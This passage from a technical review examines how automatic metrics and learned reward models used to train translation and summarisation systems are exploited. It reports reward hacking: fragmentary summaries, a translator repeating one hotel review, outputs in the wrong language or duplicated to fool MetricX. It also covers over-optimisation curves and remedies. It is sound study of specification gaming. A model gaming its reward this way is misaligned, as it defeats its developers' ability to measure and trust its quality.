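This is stronger evidence against ROUGE than it may seem, because poor generalisation from the training data can't explain the decline. The selection used ROUGE scores computed against a human-written summary of the same post, which a trained model doesn't have at test time.

ROUGE also became less informative as the summaries got better. When people compared two summaries from the same supervised model, they preferred the one with the higher ROUGE score about 57% of the time. For two summaries from a model trained on human feedback, this fell to about 50%, no better than chance. The feedback models had slightly lower ROUGE scores than the supervised ones on this task, but people liked their summaries far more. They preferred the small feedback model's summaries to the references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size.

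The references are part of the problem. On a set of news articles, Stiennon and colleagues' raters gave the reference summaries 5.54 out of 7 and the article's first three sentences 6.23. Adjusting for length reduced the three sentences' score to 5.68, still slightly higher than the references'. The researchers examined 20 cases where raters strongly preferred the three sentences. The reference left out a key point in 13 of them and contained information that was not in the article in 10. Once a model writes better than its references, rewarding it for resembling them can't improve its writing further.

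### A generator trained by learning to search

Lampouras and Vlachos (2016), in *Imitation learning for language generation from unaligned data*, trained a system with LOLS, the algorithm with separate roll-in and roll-out policies, to turn lists of facts about hotels and restaurants into sentences. The training loss combined BLEU, ROUGE and the share of facts the sentence left out. They recruited 202 fluent but non-native English speakers, and at least three rated each text for fluency or informativeness from 1 to 6. The comparison systems came from other groups.

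| Dataset | System | BLEU | Facts left out | Fluency | Informativeness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BAGEL (restaurants) | Perceptron with hand-written rules | 56.7 | 24.2% | 5.15 | 4.53 |
| BAGEL (restaurants) | LOLS | 54.2 | 16.7% | 4.79 | 5.24 |
| SF restaurants | Recurrent network | 74.5 | 2.5% | 4.49 | 5.29 |
| SF restaurants | LOLS | 66.0 | 0.2% | 4.23 | 5.36 |
| SF hotels | Recurrent network | 86.5 | 0.9% | 4.41 | 5.36 |
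| SF hotels | LOLS | 80.0 | 0.3% | 4.68 | 5.19 |

Only the BAGEL differences are statistically significant. On that dataset, judges rated the LOLS generator less fluent but more informative, and its cost function rewards informativeness by penalizing missing facts. But the systems differ in so many ways that we can't tell from the ratings what training on BLEU or ROUGE contributed. A version of the same generator trained with MLE would have been a better comparison.

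The SF results are more informative about BLEU than about LOLS. LOLS trailed by 8.5 BLEU points on restaurants, but neither human rating differed significantly. Much of that gap came from inputs that occur many times in the test set. In an extreme case, a bare "goodbye" appears 176 times. When Lampouras and Vlachos counted each input once, the gap on restaurants shrank to 3.5 points, and LOLS moved ahead by 2.3 on hotels.

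### Automatic and human rankings at WMT

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a yearly competition in which people judge the leading systems. By 2025 the entrants and organisers had mostly moved from BLEU to learned metrics and language-model judges. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes an automatic score, AutoRank, that for most languages averages three learned metrics and ratings from two language models. A score of 1 is best. For the human ranking, annotators marked the errors in each passage and usually then scored it from 0 to 100.

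Many entrants also used metrics to choose among candidate translations. In minimum Bayes risk decoding, a system generates many candidates and uses a metric to pick the one that agrees best with the others. In quality-estimation re-ranking, it picks the candidate with the highest score from a metric that needs no reference translation. The organisers warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) that automatic scores might favour such systems, and said that the human ranking would replace the automatic one.

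The clearest case was Shy-hunyuan-MT, which was trained by group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) with rewards from a larger version of one of AutoRank's metrics and from a language-model judge of the same type as AutoRank's. It ranked first on AutoRank in 15 of the 16 language pairs that people judged. Human raters put it in the leading group for only three of those 15 (Czech–Ukrainian, English–Italian and English–Korean). In the other 12, its best possible human rank was second in four pairs, third to fifth in five, and sixth or lower in three. The raters put Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model, in the top group of machine systems for 14 of the 16 pairs, though its AutoRank score was often 3 or worse.

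The metric training may still have helped. In the category for open models with at most 20 billion parameters, Shy-hunyuan-MT was the best system in 10 language pairs. No version without the GRPO stage was entered, so the reward's contribution to that success is unknown.

Laniqo and IRB-MT, two of the weaker systems, illustrate the effect of decoding. Laniqo adapted a 9-billion-parameter model and used both selection methods. IRB-MT used a 12-billion-parameter model without adapting it, relying on prompts and reasoning. People judged both systems in nine language pairs. Higher human scores are better, and negative scores are error penalties.

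| Language pair | Laniqo, AutoRank | IRB-MT, AutoRank | Laniqo, human | IRB-MT, human |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Czech–German | 10.3 | 12.4 | 70.0 | 71.7 |
| Czech–Ukrainian | 7.7 | 9.1 | 83.4 | 82.7 |
| English–Chinese | 9.3 | 9.5 | 70.5 | 76.5 |
| English–Estonian | 5.2 | 11.4 | 48.6 | 32.4 |
| English–Italian | 7.6 | 10.2 | 53.4 | 60.3 |
| English–Korean | 9.2 | 8.6 | −9.1 | −5.6 |
| English–Russian | 8.8 | 10.1 | 56.2 | 65.4 |
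| English–Ukrainian | 7.7 | 8.2 | 79.8 | 82.9 |
| Japanese–Chinese | 11.3 | 12.4 | −18.3 | −13.9 |

AutoRank ranked Laniqo higher in eight pairs, but human judges ranked the other system higher in six of those. Metric-based selection may not be the only reason, since the two systems use different base models, but this is the pattern the organisers had warned about.

Egyptian Arabic is the most extreme example. The four systems with the best AutoRank scores all got human scores below 4 out of 100, while GPT-4.1, with an AutoRank of 6.7, got 77. Kocmi and colleagues note that systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic, and that quality-estimation metrics would probably miss this because they usually aren't told the target language. Optimising such a metric gives a system no reason to choose the right dialect.

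The human ranking has weaknesses too. Agreement between annotators ranged widely, with a correlation of 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic but only 0.23 for English–Chinese. A researcher with translation experience re-annotated 40 English–Serbian documents. GPT-4.1 led Shy-hunyuan-MT by 93.8 to 86.4 in the official scores for those documents but trailed it by 82.8 to 85.8 in the new ones. Annotators also saw only the systems selected by AutoRank, so a good system that the metrics underrated could have dropped out before anyone read its translations.

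Human judges do sometimes confirm a gain from training on a learned metric. Direct Quality Optimization, described in the *Proceedings of the Tenth Conference on Machine Translation*, uses a quality-estimation model in place of human preferences, and its developers report improvements in both automatic and human evaluation. WMT (2026) again planned to have people evaluate the systems in that year's competition.

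### Why the results differ

The size of the metric gain explains much of the contrast between the two translation studies. In Shen and colleagues' test, MRT led by about 30 percentage points after an average gain of 6.4 BLEU points. If the lead shrinks in proportion to the gain, a gain of 0.6 BLEU points, typical of the stronger models of 2017 and 2018, would produce a lead of about 3 percentage points. Distinguishing that lead from chance would take 3,000 to 4,000 sentences. The comparisons with MLE described here used 100 to 500 sentences or articles, so for most published gains, a null result from raters would be very weak evidence that quality had not improved.

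The baseline matters because a weak one makes mistakes that lower both metric scores and human ratings. Shen and colleagues started from a weak baseline, which did not always beat an older phrase-based system. Google's decoder already corrected for output length and favoured translations that covered the whole source sentence. On the development set, reinforcement learning added 1.7 BLEU points with plain beam search but only 0.8 with those corrections. The decoder could therefore provide about half of the benefit, and the raters saw only what reinforcement learning could add beyond that.

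Paulus and colleagues' baseline was weak by later standards, and the gain of 3.6 ROUGE-L points was not small, but neither factor would have predicted the unreadable summaries. The summaries were unreadable because the model could raise its score by writing fragments, which is reward hacking. BLEU is harder to exploit this way because each break between fragments reduces the number of longer n-grams that match.

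A metric's agreement with people matters most for comparisons between good systems. ROUGE's agreement with raters was already weak for ordinary summaries and vanished for better ones. AutoRank separates strong from weak translations in most languages, but translators seldom favoured the one it ranked highest. A high average correlation across all systems can hide this problem, because good systems are easy to tell from bad ones.

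## Neural metrics as training rewards

Learned metrics such as COMET and BLEURT can give credit for a good paraphrase, and they agree with human judgments better than BLEU and ROUGE do, so researchers have increasingly trained on them instead. But researchers measured that agreement on ordinary translations, and training can push a model towards very different outputs.

According to *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025), rewards that compare meaning led to disfluent text less often than rewards that match words. Researchers could then check a new metric against human ratings before training on it. BLEURT, for example, was released in 2020, evaluated in that year's WMT comparison of metrics, and used as a reward by 2021.

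The reward models used to train chatbots do the same job as metrics, since both take an output and return a score that should match human judgement. Yet Gehrmann found that researchers in the two fields rarely cite each other, with citations from one field to the other making up less than 10% of the total.

### What agreement with people covers

WMT measures how often a metric ranks two translation systems in the same order as people do, and how often it does so for two translations of a single sentence. On the 2022 data, COMET-22 ordered 84% of system pairs correctly and MetricX 85%, but their accuracy on single sentences was only 57% and 59% (Tan, Mitani and colleagues, 2025, *Remedy-R*). The sentence figures count ties as a third outcome, so 50% is not the chance level. Errors on individual sentences partly cancel out over a whole test set, but training compares translations of one sentence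 at a time.

A small learned metric can compete with a large language model. Gehrmann tested CometKiwi, a 2022 metric with 550 million parameters, on pairs of translations that are hard to tell apart. CometKiwi picked the translation people had rated higher 86% of the time for English–Chinese and 68% for English–German, compared with 80% and 61% for GPT-4o. For translations into English, it did much worse than GPT-4o.

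These figures all concern translations that a working system might produce. Tan and colleagues also scored outputs that no competent system would give, with 100 as the best possible score:

| Output | XCOMET | COMET-22 | GPT-4 as judge | Remedy-R, 32 billion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing at all | 74 | 57 | 14 | 0 |
| A copy of the source | 82 | 70 | 11 | 3 |
| A fluent translation into the wrong language | 86 | 68 | 14 | 8 |
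| An unrelated sentence | 20 | 45 | 1 | 1 |

A metric can do well at WMT and still give an empty translation 74 points. Remedy-R writes an analysis before it gives a score, but reasoning alone doesn't explain its robustness, because the 7-billion-parameter version gave 77 points to untranslated copies of the source. The Remedy-R paper uses the metric to revise translations but doesn't train a translator on it, so nobody knows how robust it would be as a training reward.

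### One hotel review for a thousand sentences

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, tested metrics by training models on them. They first trained transformers by maximum likelihood (MLE) on English–German, English–Chinese and English–Finnish, in both directions, then continued with minimum risk training (MRT) on one metric at a time. For each sentence, MRT compared 12 candidates from beam search. They kept the checkpoint that scored highest on the metric they were optimising.

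Besides BLEU, BLEURT and COMET, they tested three other metrics. BERTScore matches words by their vectors in a pretrained language model. BARTScore uses the probability that a pretrained text generator assigns to the translation. UniTE, like COMET, starts from the pretrained model XLM-RoBERTa and is trained on human ratings. The table shows the percentage change in every score after MRT on English–German. A fall of more than 100% means that a positive score became negative.

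| Training | BLEU | BERTScore | BARTScore | BLEURT | COMET | UniTE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BLEU | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| BERTScore | +0.7 | +0.7 | −0.2 | +0.7 | +4.6 | +4.3 |
| BARTScore | −100 | −177 | +92.2 | −79.8 | −574 | −397 |
| BLEURT | −100 | −107 | −20.3 | +15.0 | −435 | −423 |
| COMET | −14.8 | −3.0 | −0.9 | +1.7 | +13.4 | +10.9 |
| UniTE | −31.7 | −11.5 | −3.1 | −0.4 | +2.7 | +19.1 |

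Training on BLEU produced no improvement here and less than 1% in the other directions. Yan and colleagues expected this because they had already chosen the MLE checkpoint by its BLEU score.

Training on BLEURT raised the model's BLEURT score by 15% but made its translations useless. For 689 of the 3,003 test sentences, the model produced the same German hotel review, which praises the location and the staff twice and contains the non-word "hilfehilfsbereit" (roughly "helphelpful"). For another 386, it produced the same text with one letter capitalised. This review scores 0.87 on BLEURT when the reference is "123" and 0.90 when it is "a". The entropy of the outputs, a measure of their variety, fell from 11.55 bits to 6.58, about the entropy of 96 equally common sentences.

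The damage from BLEURT depended heavily on the direction of translation:

| Direction | BLEU before MRT | BLEURT training: BLEURT | BLEURT training: BLEU | COMET training: COMET | COMET training: BLEU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English–German | 28.4 | +15.0% | −100% | +13.4% | −14.8% |
| English–Chinese | 37.2 | +29.0% | −96.8% | +7.0% | −5.9% |
| English–Finnish | 28.7 | +2.2% | −51.2% | +2.0% | −12.2% |
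| German–English | 31.4 | +0.4% | −1.3% | +7.4% | −5.1% |
| Chinese–English | 45.4 | +1.7% | −7.1% | +16.5% | −7.1% |
| Finnish–English | 38.1 | +0.3% | −3.7% | +1.5% | −2.6% |

The two ruined models had the largest gains in BLEURT. For translation into English, BLEURT peaked after 100 to 550 updates and the translations stayed intact. For English–German, it kept rising for 5,750 updates. An unusually large gain on a learned metric is therefore a reason to read the outputs before trusting the metric.

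The COMET results are harder to judge. BLEU fell from 28.4 to 24.2 on English–German. UniTE scores rose in all six directions, but UniTE shares a pretrained model with COMET and may share its faults. BLEURT, which starts from a different pretrained model, also rose in all six, though never by more than 1.7%. The models may have learned to convey the meaning in words that differ from the reference, as Yan and colleagues suggest, or they may have learned something that several neural metrics score too highly. No human raters evaluated the translations, so the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

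### Two causes

Yan and colleagues trace part of the problem to the training data. Their English–German corpus contains many near-identical hotel reviews, so the translator can easily produce such sentences whatever the input. BLEURT was trained partly on large amounts of synthetic data, and they suspect that this made it score the same kind of sentence too generously. The translator can therefore drift towards hotel reviews without being penalised by the metric.

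They did not test this by removing the reviews and retraining. The English–Chinese model, which used a different corpus, also collapsed, so the reviews probably better explain which sentence the German model converged on than why it collapsed.

The other cause is how a metric computes its score. BARTScore gives a text a high score if a language model assigns it a high probability, and simple repetition gets a high probability. The German–English model trained on BARTScore translated 141 test sentences as the same long string of "Mallorca!". When Yan and colleagues used the probability of the reference given the translation as the score, the model instead learned suffixes that it could add to a correct translation without lowering the score.

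### Mixing in likelihood or a second metric

Yan and colleagues tried two remedies on English–German. The first was to add the likelihood loss to the MRT loss on BLEURT. With 40 to 60% of the weight on MRT, the collapse disappeared. BLEU and BERTScore stayed level, while BLEURT, COMET and UniTE rose. Paulus and colleagues had fixed their ROUGE-trained summariser in the same way.

The mixture gained less on the three learned metrics than MRT alone stopped before the collapse, although MRT alone lost some BLEU and BERTScore. The likelihood loss also needs reference translations, so it can't be used for languages that lack them.

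The second remedy is to train on two metrics at once. Combining BLEURT with either BERTScore or COMET brought the entropy back to 11.55 bits, the same as for the human translations. BLEURT with COMET raised COMET and UniTE scores by about 14.5%, while BLEU and BERTScore scores remained steady. Evidently, a single sentence that scores well on BLEURT for every input doesn't also score well on COMET.

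This is good evidence against total collapse, but only for one translation direction. It is weaker evidence about quality, because one of the rising metrics was part of the reward and the other is closely related to it. Yan and colleagues add that their method can expose a fault only if the metrics do not all share it.

### How far a proxy can be pushed

BLEURT's curve, in which the trained score rises as quality collapses, is an extreme case of over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first systematic measurements of such curves in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human ratings would have cost too much, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters to label 100,000 pairs of answers to general instructions. They trained smaller proxy reward models on 90,000 of the pairs, optimised a language model against each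 proxy, and tracked the gold score.

They measured how far the optimised model had moved from its starting point by the KL divergence between the two, and wrote d for its square root. The gold score followed one formula when they sampled n answers and kept the one with the best proxy score, and another with reinforcement learning:

- best of n: R = d (α − β d)
- reinforcement learning: R = d (α − β log d)

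Here α is roughly the initial rate of improvement, and β sets how quickly the proxy's faults reduce it. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the best-of-n formula gives a gold score that peaks at 1.0 when d is 2, which corresponds to choosing among about 150 answers. At d = 3, or 22,000 answers, the gold score has dropped to 0.75, although the proxy score is still climbing. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

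Larger proxies and more training data gave higher gold scores. Below about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance. Quadrupling the data helped a lot, but making four passes over the same data made no difference. A larger language model gained less from optimisation but did not exploit the proxy more.

Independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy would not produce such a peak. If the true score is also normally distributed and has the same variance as the noise, half of any gain on the proxy is a gain in the true score, and further optimisation never lowers the true score. Gao and colleagues conclude that the decline must have another cause, such as noise with a different distribution or a proxy that fails on unusual outputs. The hotel review fits the second explanation.

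Later work found a similar decline in *direct alignment* methods, which train on preferences without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by GPT-4's preferences and found that the reinforcement learning formula fits these methods too. Correcting for answer length changed the curve but did not remove the decline. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the decline can begin before the first pass through the training data is complete.

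True quality does not always rise and then fall as a proxy is optimised. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that a proxy that is wrong by the same amount for every output still ranks outputs perfectly. It also summarises an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues (2025) of selection at test time, in which true quality can rise throughout, rise and fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. The result depends on whether the proxy's errors favour the outputs that optimisation makes more common. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that earlier studies often took the proxy as given. It treats how far a model may move during optimisation and how much preference data is used to build the proxy as separate budgets.

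The usual safeguard is a penalty on the KL divergence from the starting model. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty only stopped the model sooner. At any given distance from the starting model, it left the gold score unchanged and made the proxy overstate quality more. They warn that this may depend on their settings. A distance limit also doesn't carry over between methods, because reinforcement learning moves the model much further than best-of-n for the same gain.

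### Translating into the wrong language

Metrics that need no reference translation are attractive for languages with few translated texts, since any sentence in the source language can serve as training data. However, these metrics can compare the output only with the source. In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) trained language models this way with group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), using MetricX without references as the reward.

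A Qwen model with half a billion parameters, trained with reference-free MetricX scores as the reward, learned to write its translation twice in every output. MetricX can also score a translation against a reference, and in both modes it reads the texts as one joined input. It therefore treated the second copy as a reference that the first copy matched perfectly.

A larger model, LLaMAX3 with 8 billion parameters, started answering in the wrong language. MetricX doesn't account for which language the user requested. When Liu and colleagues asked for Chinese and got Korean, the output scored −2.36 on MetricX's scale from −25 to 0, and 97.9 out of 100 on xCOMET, another leading metric.

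They fixed the reward in two steps. First, any output that a language detector identifies as the wrong language gets the minimum score of −25. Second, an added component rewards word alignment, which is how much the words of the source and translation overlap in meaning. Omissions and additions lower it. The table shows scores for translation from seven languages. spBLEU is BLEU computed on a fixed set of word pieces. In the xCOMET column, wrong-language outputs get the minimum score.

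| Reward | Wrong language | Tokens per translation | spBLEU | xCOMET |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting model) | 7.7% | 83 | 15.7 | 65.7 |
| MetricX | 92.4% | 40 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| MetricX and language check | 4.0% | 79 | 12.4 | 70.8 |
| MetricX, language check and word alignment | 4.4% | 65 | 18.1 | 70.3 |
| Human reference | 0% | 62 | – | – |

The third row best shows why xCOMET alone can mislead. With the language check in place, xCOMET rose by 5 points, but spBLEU was more than 3 points below its starting value because the model was padding its translations with extra content. Word alignment fixed this but lowered xCOMET by half a point.

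All these runs included a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01. Wrong-language output still rose from 8% to 92%, so a penalty of this size does not protect against a flaw this large in the reward. Liu and colleagues do not report a run with a stronger penalty.

Evaluations not used as the reward support the repaired version. The average rating from Gemini 3 Flash, which judged the translations with access to references, rose from 57.3 to 67.0. Human annotators preferred the trained model to the starting model in 42% of cases for Azerbaijani–Portuguese, with 34% ties, and in 51% for English–Kannada, with 39% ties. Few of the translation experiments with learned rewards include a check that is independent of the reward.

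Some of the gain on learned metrics may still be inflated. Liu and colleagues also sampled 32 translations per sentence, kept the one with the highest repaired reward, and fine-tuned the starting model on the selected translations by MLE. This milder use of the same reward achieved 70% of GRPO's spBLEU gain, but only 36% of its gain on MetricX and xCOMET. GRPO's additional optimisation thus improved the metric in the reward and its close relative more than it improved spBLEU.

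The weight on word alignment also has to be tuned. As it rose from 0 to 20, spBLEU on the validation set improved from 12.9 to 19.7, while the learned metrics worsened slightly. At 25, all three scores were worse than at 20. Liu and colleagues chose 20 based on its spBLEU score, so spBLEU is not a fully held-out metric either.

### When one reward drowns out another

Adding rewards together only works if each of them affects training. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) shows that a reward whose scores vary little has little effect in GRPO, which adds up the rewards for each output and then standardises the total. If two rewards are uncorrelated and have standard deviations of 1 and 5, the training signal has a correlation of 0.20 with the first and 0.98 with the second. MO-GRPO standardises each reward before adding them, which makes both correlations 0.71.

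They tested this on translation into Japanese, with BLEURT and a readability score as rewards. They then used GPT-4o-mini, which was not used in training, to compare the trained model's translations with the starting model's.

| Starting model | Training | BLEURT | Readability | Preferred to starting model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, 3 billion parameters | None | 0.65 | 0.67 | – |
| Llama, 3 billion parameters | GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
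| Llama, 3 billion parameters | MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |
| Sarashina, 3 billion parameters | None | 0.66 | 0.70 | – |
| Sarashina, 3 billion parameters | GRPO | 0.62 | 0.86 | 66.0% |
| Sarashina, 3 billion parameters | MO-GRPO | 0.69 | 0.76 | 76.8% |

Under GRPO, the Llama model improved its readability score by avoiding difficult Japanese characters, and eventually wrote in English instead of Japanese. In one example, an English paraphrase of the English source has a near-perfect readability score of 0.99. Its BLEURT score is still 0.57, compared with 0.69 for a real translation.

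On English–Chinese, with a different readability score, 68.7% of the GRPO model's outputs were not in Chinese, compared with 14.7% for the starting model and 5.6% for MO-GRPO. Ichihara and colleagues then tried a more obvious fix, a large penalty for outputs in the wrong language. With the penalty, GRPO's share fell to 1.2%, and GPT-4o-mini preferred its translations to the starting model's 71.5% of the time, up from 33.2%. MO-GRPO reached 74.0%. Most of the benefit therefore came from fixing the language problem, which the penalty could do only after someone had identified it.

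Balancing the rewards is useful even before anyone has identified a flaw in one of them, because any other reward that gives low scores to outputs exploiting the flaw keeps its influence. It can't help if none of the rewards gives those outputs low scores. Giving every reward equal influence is also a poor choice if some are less reliable than others. Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments had no human raters.

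### Updating the reward

A reward model learns from outputs the translator produced before its own training. As the translator changes, its outputs look less and less like those examples. In *RIVAL*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) saw this with Chinese–English video subtitles. They trained a reward model to tell GPT-4o's translations from those of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and it was right 99.5% of the time.

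Then they trained the Qwen model on this reward with GRPO. It learned to add content that was not in the source, and it performed worse than a model fine-tuned on GPT-4o's translations. The reward model's scores kept rising, but GPT-4o's ratings showed the gap to the strong translations narrowing at first and then widening, much like Gao and colleagues' curve. The 99.5% accuracy had shown only that the two sets of translations were easy to tell apart.

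RIVAL retrains the reward model on the translator's latest outputs and some older ones, then trains the translator again. On subtitles, GPT-4o rated the starting model 3.13 and the fine-tuned one 3.46. RIVAL scored 3.26 after the first round, which used the original reward model, then 3.68 after one update to the reward model and 3.53 after a second. The CometKiwi score continued to rise in the last round, from 66.3 to 66.5, while GPT-4o's rating fell. GPT-4o is a biased judge because it wrote the translations that the reward model learned to prefer.

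Li and colleagues concluded that updating alone does not keep training on course. They gave the reward model a second task, predicting a translation's BLEU score without seeing the reference, and added the prediction to the reward. These are the results on English–Chinese test data from WMT, where the starting model had a BLEU score of 31.5 and a CometKiwi score of 65.4:

| Reward | BLEU, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | CometKiwi, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
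| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preference only | 33.3 | 31.7 | 30.1 | 69.6 | 70.8 | 71.9 |
| Preference and predicted BLEU | 34.8 | 38.6 | 39.4 | 69.1 | 69.7 | 72.6 |

The two metrics moved further apart with every update when the reward left out predicted BLEU, but both rose when it was included. The 9-point BLEU difference in the last round is expected, since the model was trained partly on BLEU. CometKiwi, which was not in the reward, improved by only 0.7.

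Ordinary fine-tuning reached 38.8 BLEU and 71.4 CometKiwi on the same data. RIVAL beat it by only 0.6 BLEU and 1.2 CometKiwi points, after three rounds of GRPO with a 72-billion-parameter reward model retrained between rounds. But RIVAL kept more of the model's ability in other languages. On English–German, which was not in the training data, BLEU fell from 27.2 to 25.3 with RIVAL and to 22.2 with fine-tuning.

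### Judging with the metric that did the tuning

A learned metric favours outputs that it has helped to shape, a bias that *Adding Chocolate to Mint* calls metric interference. Besides the selection of training data, the paper studies minimum Bayes risk decoding, with a metric picking among 20 candidate translations. These are results for English–Chinese, with lower scores better for MetricX:

| Metric used to pick | BLEU | COMET | BLEURT | MetricX |
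| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (greedy decoding) | 44.5 | 87.2 | 72.9 | 1.40 |
| COMET | 40.2 | 88.4 | 72.6 | 1.30 |
| BLEURT | 39.1 | 87.1 | 74.3 | 1.29 |

Choosing outputs with COMET raises the COMET score by 1.2 points, a gap that would normally mean people prefer the higher-scoring system more than 90% of the time. But the BLEURT score falls slightly, and the BLEU score falls by a large amount.

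The paper then compares COMET on individual sentences with chrF, a metric that counts matching character sequences. When a larger model replaces a smaller one, the two metrics agree on the direction of change for more than 70% of sentences. Choosing translations by COMET score lowers agreement to about 63%, and in most of the new disagreements COMET rises while chrF falls. Translations with unchanged chrF scores gain almost 2 COMET points on average. Comparing COMET with human scores from WMT shows the same distortion.

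Evaluating with a different learned metric, a common precaution, does not solve the problem. Picking translations by BLEURT also inflates COMET scores, though by less. The two metrics correlate at 0.75 on single sentences, partly because they have similar training data and architectures. Language models used as judges show the same bias. Choosing Chinese–English translations with Prometheus, an open judge model, raised its own rating from 3.54 to 4.06 out of 5, while COMET and chrF scores both fell.

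A metric from another family gives a better warning, as BLEU did for the hotel reviews, but it also gives false alarms. Choosing translations with a neural metric usually lowers BLEU, yet in earlier human evaluations people preferred the results to those of greedy decoding. A fall in BLEU therefore shows that the metrics disagree, and someone has to read the translations to find out which is right.

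*Adding Chocolate to Mint* proposes a statistical correction called MintAdjust. It learns to predict COMET's score for a translation from the scores of many other metrics, using only systems that COMET did not influence. For a system that COMET did influence, it reports the predicted score instead of the real one. On WMT data from 2024, MintAdjust ranked systems and single translations more accurately than COMET and other leading metrics for most language pairs, especially among the best systems. It also did better than AutoRank, the organisers' combined score. MintAdjust depends on the other metrics being less biased, so it would not correct a fault that they all share.

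Gehrmann accepts that a reward model nobody can exploit is probably impossible, and recommends that the two fields share methods but keep separate models for training and evaluation.
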